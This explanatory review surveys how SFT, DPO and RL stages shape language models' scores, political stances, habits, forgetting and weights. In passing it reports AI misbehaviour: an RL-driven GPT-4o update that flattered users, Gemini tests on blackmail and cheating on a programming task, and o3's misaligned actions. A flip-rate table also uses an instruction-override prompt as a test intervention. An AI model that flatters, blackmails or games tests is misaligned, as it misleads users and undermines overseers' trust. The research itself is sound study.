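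After the same RL training, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 43% on mathematics when it started from a PEAR checkpoint and 39% when it started from an ordinary SFT checkpoint. The difference was much larger for a 1.5B DeepSeek model, 39% against 14%, but ordinary SFT had probably damaged that model. It scored 1% on the 2024 AIME after ordinary SFT and RL, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 28.7% for the original model in a different test set-up. PEAR checkpoints don't necessarily score higher than ordinary SFT checkpoints before RL, so comparing them at the end of SFT could miss the benefit.

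### A higher score, then a collapse

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, used SFT to teach a 30B Qwen3 reasoning model to run Python code while solving mathematics problems. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote the training examples. At first the model called the tool far more often, but its accuracy fell and more answers hit the token limit, because many calls repeated earlier checks or made no progress. With further training, pass@1 and pass@8 rose, but the gains later levelled off and the model began to copy incidental features of GPT-OSS-120B's answers, such as their length.

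They then started RL from the checkpoints after 1, 8 and 16 passes (epochs) of SFT. Training collapsed when it started from epoch 1 or 16, but not from epoch 8. The epoch-1 model used the tool often but badly, and RL that rewarded only the final answer amplified the bad tool use. The epoch-16 model had a higher pass@1 than the epoch-8 model, so a developer choosing between them by that score would have picked the one whose RL training collapsed.

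Epoch 16 stood out for the mismatch between the program that generates answers and the program that computes gradients. The two programs' probabilities for the same tokens differed about five times as much as at epoch 8. Small differences distort the updates most for unlikely tokens. A gap of 0.0004 hardly changes the ratio of the two probabilities when they are near 0.5, but when they are 0.0001 and 0.0005, the same gap makes one five times the other.

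Cheng and colleagues suspect that the model had partly overfitted to its teacher. During tool use, the context includes the program's output, which the model didn't write. In such contexts, the over-trained model more often wrote extremely unlikely tokens.

The collapse may depend on the RL settings as well as the checkpoint. In a separate test, RL collapsed with four updates per batch of answers but was stable with one. Some GRPO recipes also collapse on some seeds and not others, so three starting points are too few to establish a general rule about epochs. Cheng and colleagues choose the stopping point by pass@k and answer length, and their final recipe uses 8 epochs for the 30B model and 12 for a 4B model.

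### Shorter answers before RL

The Olmo team saw a reversal between DPO and RL. For the Instruct models, limiting length differences in the chat pairs used for DPO (length control) made answers much shorter and lowered scores on AIME and MATH. The team preferred the length-controlled model in informal tests and accepted the lower scores.

RL produced a better model when it started from the length-controlled checkpoint. Scores also rose more steadily on most benchmarks, while RL from a higher-scoring DPO checkpoint without length control tended to show signs of instability or decline earlier.

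For the 7B model, the team suspects that the limit of 8,000 tokens during RL explains the result. If a checkpoint needs 9,000 tokens for a hard problem, all its attempts fail and GRPO gets no training signal from that problem. A checkpoint that needs 5,000 tokens can earn rewards and still has room for longer reasoning. But the team tried a limit of 16,000 tokens and found little change in the scores. That counts against the explanation, unless those runs started from length-controlled checkpoints, whose answers would seldom have reached the lower limit anyway.

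### Crediting a stage for later gains

A stage can therefore matter mainly through what it makes possible later. Let S and S′ be two versions of a stage, both starting from checkpoint c, and let R be the RL that follows. The difference they make to the final model is

Y(R(S(c))) − Y(R(S′(c))) = [Y(S(c)) − Y(S′(c))] + [RL's gain after S − RL's gain after S′].

A score taken at the end of the stage measures only the first bracket. Let S be unrepeated data and S′ repeated data in the MATH-500 example from the *Quagmires* study. The first bracket is then −5 and the total is about +6, so the second bracket is about +11. Anyone who saw only the unrepeated recipe's checkpoints would credit those 11 points to RL, although the choice of SFT data produced them. Similarly, part of the 12 points that the 7B Instruct model gained on AIME 2025 during RL may be due to length control in DPO. The opposite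 error is also possible, as with Qwen3-4B-Base, where large gains from SFT mostly disappeared after RL.

Base checkpoints raise the same problem when SFT is the next stage. *No Second Run* (2026) measures how fast a checkpoint learns from post-training data by fitting

s(N) = b + k · log₁₀(N/N₀),

where N is the amount of SFT data, b is the score at the first measurement (N₀), and k is the gain from each tenfold increase in data. A checkpoint with b = 40 and k = 5 leads one with b = 36 and k = 9 at first, but the second catches up after a tenfold increase. The better base checkpoint then depends on how much SFT the developer plans.

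### The cost of checking

The direct way to find the best start is to run the later stage from several checkpoints, but this takes a lot of compute. In the *Quagmires* study, one RL run took up to five days on eight GPUs, or 960 GPU-hours. Four runs from each of 16 checkpoints would take up to about 61,000 GPU-hours. Based on the compute used for the 32B Olmo 3 Think model, training four DPO candidates would take about 4,600 GPU-hours, and running 750 steps of RL from all four would take another 108,000.

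Stopping the RL runs early saves compute but can make the wrong starting checkpoint look best. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), a modified form of SFT left the model with higher entropy than standard SFT did. During RL, this model improved slowly at first but later overtook the one trained with standard SFT.

Kang and colleagues recommend screening candidates before RL by discarding those with both a lower score and a higher held-out loss, then ranking the rest by pass@64. To predict final scores, a team also has to run RL from a few checkpoints and fit a line to the results. With three checkpoints in the dataset-level setting, the average R² for pass@64 was 0.80 for Llama but only 0.52 for Mistral.

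If someone has already post-trained the same base model, that older checkpoint can help predict which problems a new run will improve. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) found it more informative than any signal from the base model. But part of the apparent agreement between two runs is luck, because when both gains are measured from the same base-model answers, an unlucky base score makes both look larger. When the gains were measured from separate samples of base-model answers, the agreement for one base model fell from 0.52 to 0.37, still above the 0.28 of the best base-model signal.

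Such predictions can narrow the choice of starting points, but to measure how much an earlier stage contributed to the final model, researchers still have to run the later stage both with and without the earlier one.

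## At which stage do a model's values and habits arise?

In most published experiments, a model's stances and habits form during SFT. DPO and RL can still change them a great deal, but mainly where the answers they favour differ in stance or habit from the answers they discourage. Common preference data contain few differences in stance, so later checkpoints often resemble the SFT checkpoint in stance.

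### How SFT data set a model's stances

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) infer a model's values from the stances it takes on questions that call for a judgement, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", rather than a fact, such as "What is the current immigration rate?" They selected 550 questions, 50 on each of eleven topics, from prompts written by people in 75 countries. Each checkpoint answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. The model's value on a topic consists of the averages of these three probabilities, such as 0.5 for support, 0.1 for oppose and 0.4 for neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and agreed with 92%.

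Drift magnitude is the change in the average probability of one stance between two checkpoints. Drift time is the share of training steps that pass before this probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest point. Suppose the probability of the neutral stance rises from 0.30 to 0.68 in a run of 6,000 steps and comes within the confidence interval of its peak at step 540. The drift magnitude is then +0.38 and the drift time is 0.09.

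Bhatia and colleagues found this magnitude and drift time on immigration when they ran SFT on a 3B Llama 3 base model with WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5. They saved a checkpoint only every 500 steps, and most of the change had happened by about the first one. When they trained the same base model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, the neutral stance rose by only 0.01 and support for immigration rose by 0.15.

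The two datasets differ in the same way as the two models. Among the examples related to the test topics, 72.3% were neutral in WildChat and 67% were supportive in Alpaca. In a sample of the neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals or near-refusals, so SFT passed on GPT-3.5's caution along with its answers. The developers built these datasets to teach models to follow instructions and did not choose examples for the values they expressed.

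The contrast between the two SFT models is stronger evidence than the change from the base model to either of them. Bhatia and colleagues added the word "Response:" to the base model's prompts, because a base model may not answer a question otherwise. Some of the measured drift from the base model could therefore come from the change in prompt or from learning to answer. Both SFT models received prompts in the same format, so the prompt can't explain the difference between them.

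### Is the change after SFT really minimal?

Bhatia and colleagues then trained their SFT models with PPO, DPO and SimPO on two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. SimPO is similar to DPO but needs no reference model. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers and requires the preferred answer's average to be higher by a fixed margin.

They conclude that preference training causes "minimal to no value drift". The table gives the change in the neutral stance after training on UltraFeedback.

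| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate action | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

"Minimal" understates these changes. All nine are negative, and users would notice a fall of 0.24 on climate action. SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 and lowered the neutral stance on immigration by 0.17. The neutral stance had gained 0.38 during SFT, so SimPO would have undone almost half of that gain if both figures describe the same 3B Llama model, as the surrounding results suggest. Preference training still changed the stances less than SFT on WildChat did.

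To explain why the changes were not larger, Bhatia and colleagues estimated the stances of the preferred and rejected answers in each pair and measured the distance between those stances, which they call the value gap. If the probabilities of support, neutrality and opposition are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for one answer and 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 for the other, the gap is √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14. If one answer clearly supports a policy (0.9, 0.1, 0) and the other clearly opposes it (0, 0.1, 0.9), the gap is 1.27. Most pairs in both datasets had a very small gap and differed mainly in style, such as length or tone. Because the DPO gradient partly cancels what two answers have in common, a model learns more about style than about immigration from such pairs.

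### Preference pairs that disagree

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built pairs with a wide gap between the two answers. A 72B Qwen2.5 model answered 9,453 prompts twice, once in favour of a given position and once against it. They marked the supportive answer as preferred in one set of runs and the opposing answer in another. The table shows how much the probability of the preferred stance changed for the 3B Llama model trained on WildChat.

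| Topic and preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Climate action, support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate action, oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

DPO on UltraFeedback had moved the neutral stance by at most 0.13 on the three topics, so its earlier lack of effect came from the data, not the DPO loss. But the wider value gap may not be the only difference in the data that matters. All the new prompts concern the tested topics, while most of the 60,908 UltraFeedback pairs do not. A further run on the new prompts, with pairs whose two responses take the same stance, would separate the two explanations.

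Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO moves a model only part of the way towards a stance that was rare after SFT. This fits the immigration result but not the abortion result, where opposition rose by 0.90 and so must have become the dominant stance.

The differences between the algorithms are harder to interpret, because Bhatia and colleagues trained DPO with a learning rate 20 times higher than the one they used for PPO and SimPO. They attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow larger drifts. They attribute SimPO's modest effect to its fixed margin and found that using other margins made little difference, but a higher learning rate might have made more.

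PPO also doesn't always preserve the stances from SFT. In the Alpaca experiments, PPO lowered support for climate action by 0.41 when the preferred answers opposed it. The paper reports identical drift magnitudes for a Llama and a Qwen model in these experiments, so at least one set must be wrong. If either set is right, PPO can change a model's stances substantially.

### Eleven opinion mixtures and five training sequences

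Whereas Bhatia and colleagues used one-sided pairs or whatever opinions their datasets contained, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* varies the mixture of opinions in small steps. The researchers took multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys and kept those where the majority answers of two groups differ, for example 200 questions that divide Democrats and Republicans. They reworded some of the questions 25 times each for training and held back the rest. They built eleven training sets in which the share of answers from the first group, p, ranges from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

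They trained three base models with 7B or 8B parameters using SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and all three methods with either DPO or GRPO last. In the main experiment, they varied only the last stage's mixture and used a balanced mixture for every earlier stage.

The agreement score compares how often the model picks each group's majority answer:

Agr = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂).

Here n₁ and n₂ count the answers that match the first and the second group. A score of 0.5 means equal agreement with both. The amplification score shows whether the model leans further to one side than its training data do:

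Amp = Agr − p if p is above 0.5, and p − Agr if p is below 0.5.

Suppose 70% of the training answers come from Democrats. On 100 questions, the model gives the Democratic answer 78 times, the Republican answer 18 times and some other answer 4 times. Its agreement score is 78/96 = 0.81, and its amplification score is 0.81 − 0.70 = 0.11.

All five sequences amplified the imbalance on questions that the training data covered. On the held-back questions, the models also shifted towards the more common opinions, but less than expected from the mixture. Part of the amplification could come from the scoring rule, which counts only the most probable option. A model that gives the Democratic answer a probability of 0.7 on every question would therefore score 1. But the amplification remained when the researchers used the full probabilities. It became much weaker when the models reasoned before answering.

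The training sequence affected amplification more than the choice of model or pair of groups did. SFT followed by DPO and then GRPO amplified least. The researchers suggest that DPO makes the model very confident, so its sampled answers to a question rarely differ and GRPO has little to learn from. DPO doesn't depend on varied samples, and amplification stays strong when DPO comes last.

### Why balanced data may not restore balance

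In another experiment, the researchers used SFT to give eleven copies of Llama 3.1 8B different political leanings, with Democratic agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99. They then tried to bring each copy back to 0.5. A second round of SFT did this for all eleven using data with 40% to 60% Democratic answers. DPO on balanced data barely changed their scores. To reach 0.5 with DPO, the data had to clearly favour the other side, and had to favour it more strongly when the model's initial leaning was stronger.

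The DPO loss explains this. Take a question with a Democratic answer D and a Republican answer R, and let half of the pairs prefer D and half prefer R. If m is the margin for D over R, the average loss is

−½ · log σ(m) − ½ · log σ(−m).

The DPO loss on balanced pairs is smallest at m = 0, where the ratio π(D)/π(R) is the same as in the reference model. If the reference model gives D a probability of 0.9 and R a probability of 0.1, balanced pairs train the policy to keep those odds. The SFT loss on balanced answers, −½ · log π(D) − ½ · log π(R), is smallest when both have a probability of one half, whatever the model preferred before.

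If instead a share q of the pairs prefers D, the best policy for DPO satisfies

log( π(D)/π(R) ) = log( π_ref(D)/π_ref(R) ) + (1/β) · log( q/(1 − q) ).

At β = 0.1, about 55% of the pairs must prefer R to cancel odds of 9 to 1 in favour of D. For odds of a million to 1, the share rises to 80%. Real runs may stop before they reach the optimum, in which case even more pairs must prefer R.

GRPO failed differently. From some starting points, sequences with GRPO could not reach 0.5 with any mixture in the last stage. A lack of varied attempts would also explain this. If a model almost never gives the Democratic answer, GRPO can rarely reinforce it, even when all the data reward that answer.

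The sequence SFT, DPO, GRPO preserved the most influence from the starting checkpoint, which affects how to interpret its low amplification score. In the main experiment, the stages before the last used balanced data, so a model that changed little in the last stage stayed near 0.5. If the earlier stages had used one-sided data, a model that changed little would have kept the resulting bias. Developers therefore can't rely on this sequence to prevent amplification in general.

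### Similar final scores, different stability

Two models can reach similar agreement scores in different ways and then respond differently to pressure. To measure this, the researchers took the questions on which a model gives the answer of the group it agrees with more. The flip rate is the share of these questions on which an intervention makes the model switch to the other group's answer.

The table covers Llama checkpoints with a final Democratic agreement score above 0.6, grouped by their leaning after the first stage. In each cell, the first number is for two-stage sequences and the second is for three-stage sequences.

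| Leaning after the first stage | Prompt to ignore earlier instructions and give the other answer | Scaling back the last stage's weight changes | Further fine-tuning on the other group's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 14%, 11% | 1%, 6% | 26%, 28% |
| Neutral | 39%, 54% | 13%, 8% | 29%, 41% |
| Republican | 2%, 6% | 59%, 57% | 37%, 83% |

Models that were neutral after the first stage were the easiest to sway with a prompt. A plausible reason is that balanced SFT had taught them both answers to every question, so a small influence could change which one they gave. Models that had once leaned Republican resisted the prompt but often returned to Republican answers when the researchers changed their weights. This is almost to be expected in the scaling test, because removing part of the last stage's changes restores part of the earlier model.

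These groups aren't perfectly matched. A final score above 0.6 could be 0.65 in one group and 0.95 in another, and a model that switched sides needed more one-sided data in its last stage. Some of the difference in stability may come from how strongly the models leaned at the end. Still, differences as large as 1% versus 59% make it risky to treat two checkpoints as equivalent just because they score alike on a questionnaire.

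A model can also pick up a leaning from SFT data that contain no opinions. In one study, researchers had Llama models with a political, religious or educational slant answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary benchmarks, including GSM8K word problems, then trained smaller "student" models on the answers. Students whose teachers had opposite leanings differed in the expected direction for every training sequence, benchmark and student model, across three model families. So values that seem to arise during SFT may come from an outside teacher that acquired them in its own RL stage.

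### Comparing the two studies

Differences in training data explain most of the studies' apparent disagreement about DPO. DPO on UltraFeedback barely changed the model's stances, but DPO on pairs that put one group's answer against the other's changed its survey answers considerably. The two answers in such a pair express very different values, as they do in the synthetic pairs of Bhatia and colleagues, which also had a strong effect on the model.

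Both studies always apply SFT first, so its lasting influence could come from the method or from its position. The second round of SFT overrode the first more reliably than DPO or GRPO did, which suggests that the SFT loss itself is good at replacing a stance. The flip rates suggest that being first also matters, because traces of the first stage remained after later training had changed the answers.

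The two studies also measure different things. Picking an option in a survey is a narrower task than writing a paragraph about abortion, and a model may do one without the other. Bhatia and colleagues analyze free text, but only its first 256 tokens, and a model that begins cautiously may take a side later. Neither study uses models above 8B parameters or includes the long RL runs on mathematics and code that now make up much of post-training, so they don't test whether such runs shift political stances as a side effect.

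### Habits in released checkpoints

Habits that no developer intended can also come from SFT data. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced several of Tülu 3's habits to its public training data. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, with 85% of those uses in one coding dataset, and the finished model sometimes answers a formally worded question about language with a program. About 250 other examples teach the model to reject questions with false premises, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The model then also rejected the correct premise that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

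Murray and colleagues tested some of these links by changing the SFT data. The model denied fewer true facts when the data contained fewer rejections of false inventions, or when examples of true ones were added. Tülu 3 also often ends solutions to two-part mathematics problems with the hope that the answer is correct, a phrase that follows such problems in over 100,000 training examples. Models trained without the phrase never used it, so it doesn't come from pretraining. These controlled experiments on SFT data support a causal claim that the released checkpoints alone could not.

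To follow habits through the later stages, the team measured how much a trigger changes behaviour:

effect = share of answers with the habit when the prompt contains the trigger − share when it doesn't.

The team measured three habits in the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of the 8B model: short answers in Malay and Indonesian, code without an introduction after the words "Write a Python function", and a certain style of solution to elaborately framed mathematics problems. Each effect is a difference in percentage points, so if 80% of answers to simple questions are very short in Malay and 20% are very short in English, the effect of Malay is 60 points. The habits generally persisted, though some effects grew during DPO or RLVR and others shrank. The team found no rule that would have predicted these changes.

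One of the habits lowered test scores. A mathematics dataset makes up 6.8% of the SFT data. Many of its questions contain LaTeX, a notation for formulas, and 65% of its answers call a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it sometimes invents the library's output. When the team added LaTeX commands to ordinary word problems without changing their meaning, the model used the library 50% more often and solved fewer of them. RLVR on mathematics did not remove the habit. RLVR can only discourage behavior that occurs in responses to its own prompts, so a habit may persist if its trigger is rare in those prompts. The team did not test this explanation.

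A model's habits also include how varied its answers are. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, while OLMo 2 models write stories. In the 7B model, the branching factor fell by 42.3% during SFT and 20.5% during DPO, compared with 14.9% and 25.6% in the 13B model. The stage with the larger drop can therefore differ even between two models of one family. With only one released model of each size, the comparison can't show whether this difference comes from size, data or chance.

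In a second set of public checkpoints, the branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 during SFT, and then to 2.17 with either DPO or PPO. A version of DPO that repeatedly collected new answers kept more variety. The paper suggests that new answers show the model possibilities that a fixed dataset misses. But PPO also trains on new answers, and it reduced variety as much as DPO on a fixed dataset did, so new answers alone don't explain the difference.

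Olmo 3 seems to lose little variety after SFT. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026), the 7B model's accuracy on mathematical puzzles rose through DPO and RLVR, while the variety of its first steps and solutions stayed near the SFT level. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) tested the 7B Think model on problems with several valid solutions. The model gave its most common solution 70.2% of the time after DPO and 70.1% after RLVR.

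The share changed between SFT and DPO, but the two checkpoints have different default system prompts. When the researchers gave both checkpoints the same system prompt, their tests no longer supported a change. Anyone who runs the checkpoints as Ai2 released them could easily mistake an effect of the system prompt for an effect of DPO.

**DPO reduced a habit that remained after SFT.** *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) studies models that comfort a user instead of helping. For example, someone who has lost a job and has two months of savings asks what to do first, and the model replies that they are not alone. In the benchmark's deletion test, raters ignore all purely supportive sentences and judge whether a useful answer remains. On problems that combine distress with a hard practical constraint, OLMo 2 still failed 52.3% of the time after SFT, but only 13.8% after DPO.

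The benchmark has 65 problems of this kind, so the rates correspond to 34 and 9 failures. The difference is about five standard errors even without pairing, far too large to be due to chance. A value gap may explain it, since judges comparing answers for helpfulness have a clear reason to prefer the one with practical steps but may have no reason to prefer one opinion on immigration over another. Ariel and Laban did not vary the preference data, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

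### Gemini and GPT-4o

Developers of commercial models can run comparisons that outsiders can't. *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, a 2026 research update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, compared the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had received only SFT on the Gemini data after pretraining. The tests covered dilemmas about misaligned behaviour, unsafe answers, needless refusals, cheating on a programming task and responses to 50,000 real user prompts. The SFT-only and production models scored very similarly, which the team had not expected.

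This comparison removes all training after SFT at once and shows that, for these two models, the later training made little net difference on these tests. It doesn't separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining, since the post gives no scores for the pretrained models, and the team credits the combination of both. RL could still affect safety, and one reader objected that Google's safety RL may just be weak. Another asked whether the SFT data include answers from a model with a special system prompt, in which case SFT would be passing on behaviour created elsewhere. Google DeepMind doesn't extend the result to other model families. In OpenAI's o3, misaligned actions in one test almost disappeared between the end of capability training and release, so later training can matter a lot.

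Knowing which stage produced a trait doesn't necessarily tell a developer which examples to remove. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, reports that filtering out SFT examples with an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. It examines three traits that SFT-only Gemini has and other models lack: negative emotion, confusion about dates, and blackmail in a highly contrived scenario. The phrase about correct answers in Tülu 3 was easier to remove because it was a fixed string that the Tülu 3 team could delete everywhere.

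A well-known harmful change in a production model involved RL. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It later said the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

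Returning to the earlier model stopped the sycophancy, so the update as a whole was responsible. OpenAI's account doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up reward or any other single change. A factorial experiment could separate these effects, but it would need a test for sycophancy, which OpenAI's release checks did not include at the time.

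## What can weights, activations and output probabilities show about a stage?

Output probabilities show how much a stage changed a model's answers on a given set of prompts. Comparing weights shows which of the model's stored numbers changed. Activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, can show what information the model carries. These comparisons don't require a benchmark score, but they don't directly measure ability.

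### KL divergence and forgetting

Training on one task often lowers scores on others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that the KL divergence between the models before and after training, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using either SFT or GRPO without a KL penalty. Across dozens of settings, they compared the best trade-offs between scores on the new task and on six older benchmarks. As the new score rose, the old scores hardly changed with GRPO but fell with SFT, most of all when the new task was mathematics.

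To search for the cause, they ran an experiment that needed much less compute. They trained a small network to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further on digits alone. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so "8" was a valid answer for a picture of a 4. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

The best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀ ‖ π) on the digits, where π₀ is the network before the further training and π is the network after it. A single curve based on this KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting for SFT and RL together, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of weight change and 52% to 55% for measures of activation change. In the language models, KL explained 71%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* quotes the 96% figure, which comes from the small network.

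On-policy training tends to keep the divergence small because it reweights answers the model already gives. Suppose the network sees a 4 and gives "4" a probability of 0.3, "8" a probability of 0.1 and the odd digits 0.6 in total. If training keeps only the correct samples, "4" and "8", their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. KL(π ‖ π₀) is then log 2.5, or 0.92, the smallest value possible for a network that is always right. SFT with "8" as the only label also leads to perfect accuracy, but the divergence is log 10, or 2.3. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient training ends at the closest correct solution. Their proof uses the opposite direction of KL from the one that best predicted forgetting, but the direction in the proof predicted it almost as well (93%).

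The algorithm seems to matter less than the training answers. Models trained with SFT on labels chosen to minimise the divergence forgot even less than models trained with RL. So if an SFT checkpoint has lost old skills, the cause may be its data rather than the SFT loss. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also attributes RL's lower forgetting to on-policy data. In its tests on Llama and Qwen models, removing the KL penalty from GRPO usually made little difference to forgetting, and SFT models forgot much less when they wrote new training answers before each pass.

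Later work has questioned the link between KL and forgetting. In the experiments on fine-tuning with new documents in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), larger divergences went with more forgetting for synthetic news (correlations of 0.22 to 0.54), but three of the four correlations for biomedical documents were negative. Each correlation is based on six data points and would have to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be significant, so these results neither confirm nor refute the link.

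The same experiments suggest that later training mainly damages what post-training had added. Llama 3.1 8B scored 15.6 on IFEval as a base model and 85.3 after Meta's post-training, but fine-tuning on the news lowered the score to 68.1. Its GPQA score, which post-training had not improved, fell only from 29.7 to 28.4.

RL can forget too. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained vision-language models on five very different tasks in a row and found substantial forgetting. They argue that divergence on the new task indicates forgetting only when the old and new tasks are similar. The divergence on the old task gives a guarantee:

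loss of reward on the old task ≤ B · √( H · D / 2 ),

where B is the largest possible difference in reward, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and D is the average KL per token on the old task. With B = 1 and H = 1,000, a divergence of 0.0001 per token still allows a loss of 22 percentage points. At 0.002, the bound reaches 100 points and guarantees nothing.

A checkpoint can diverge more from the original model on old tasks and still forget less. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT, then continued with a variant of GRPO. The RL checkpoint had a larger KL divergence from the original model on the old tasks than the SFT checkpoint did, but it had kept more of its old abilities.

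They also looked for the attention heads, components that pass information between tokens, that each model uses for the science questions. The SFT model's set contained 52% of the heads in the original model's set, and the RL model's set contained 68%. But random sets of the same sizes would contain 46% and 51%, so about 5 points of the 16-point difference arise only because the RL model's set is larger. The study covers a single model.

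### Why RL seems to leave most weights unchanged

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights of public checkpoints before and after a stage, counting a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. RL and preference methods such as DPO left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left 6% to 15% unchanged.

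A fixed tolerance is unreliable because weights differ greatly in size. For example, a weight that doubles from 0.00001 to 0.00002 counts as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore used a tolerance proportional to each weight. In its checkpoints, RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%.

| Training | Weights unchanged | Count by |
|---|---|---|
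| Tülu 3 8B, SFT to DPO | 81.4% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Tülu 3 70B, SFT to DPO | 95.2% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 base to R1-Zero (RL) | 86.0% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B base to Klear-Reasoner SFT | 0.6% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Klear-Reasoner SFT to RL | 69.5% | Zhu and colleagues |
| DeepSeek 1.5B to ProRL (long RL run) | 38.4% | Zhu and colleagues |

Much of this apparent stability comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two to three significant digits. A weight of 0.02 has to move by roughly 0.02/256, or 0.00008, before its stored value changes. One training step typically moves a weight by about the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.000003, which is common in RL, changing the stored weight takes about 26 steps in the same direction.

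Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that at each GRPO step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained in a 32-bit format instead, performance was identical but no weights stayed unchanged. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the previously unchanged weights changed too.

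The share of unchanged weights is therefore a poor way to compare stages with different learning rates. For Olmo 3 Think 32B, the DPO rate was 0.00000007, roughly a thousandth of the SFT rates. At that rate, the weight of 0.02 would need more than 1,100 steps in one direction to change its stored value. Most stored weights would probably stay the same during DPO, regardless of what the model learned from the preference pairs.

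Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation, because training programs keep a 32-bit copy of the weights in which small steps add up. They think the pretrained model's structure steers RL towards certain weights, and *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) adopts their account. In one group of weights, the sets of weights changed by five RL runs from the same model overlapped by 0.58 on average, against 0.43 expected by chance. Rounding could produce some of this overlap too, since small weights change their stored value more easily and all five runs began with the same small weights.

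The training data also affect how many weights change. In the comparisons by Mukherjee and colleagues, SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. So a sparse change isn't a reliable sign of RL.

A small change in the weights does not imply a small change in behaviour. In Tülu 3 8B, DPO changed 18.6% of the weights, or about 1.5 billion, spread over nearly all parts of the network. Small changes can also add up. Suppose a unit sums 4,096 inputs, each +1 or −1, and training changes 800 of its weights by 0.0001 each. If every change has the same sign as its input, the sum rises by 0.08. If the signs are random, the sum typically moves by only about 0.003.

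### What a probe can read

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a particular fact from a model's activations. In a September 2026 study, Ravulapalli and Chadha tested how well OLMo 2 7B recalls the item paired with a name. They used probes to predict that item from the activations at the last token.

Probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 during SFT and then levelled off. Recall followed a similar pattern, with failures falling from 194 to 58 per 400 trials during SFT and then only to 49 and 48 in later stages. If the trials are treated as independent, the change in failures during DPO is less than one standard error, so only the SFT change is clear.

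The probe could already identify most items in the base model, even though that model answered only 51.5% of the trials correctly. SFT may therefore have made existing information easier to read, or taught the model to use it, rather than teaching the model to keep track of the pairs. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that their observational comparison doesn't establish which stage formed the representation.

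A probe that succeeds where the model fails also doesn't prove that the information was lost on the way to the output. Suppose the right item is either "key" or "lamp". The model always gives "key" a score of 0, and gives "lamp" −2 when "key" is right and −1 when "lamp" is right. It answers "key" every time, but you can still tell which item is right from the score for "lamp". Ravulapalli and Chadha compared two classifiers on the errors of a late pretraining checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B, a small research model. They detected no advantage for the classifier that read the final activations over the one that read only the output scores.

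In Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero for code, recall with ten pairs in the prompt fell from 0.590 to 0.510 over 2,400 RL steps, while a probe refitted at each checkpoint showed no trend. This suggests that the model became worse at using the information, but the lack of a trend in the probe doesn't prove that the information stayed intact. With 300 trials per checkpoint, the fall in recall is also only about two standard errors.

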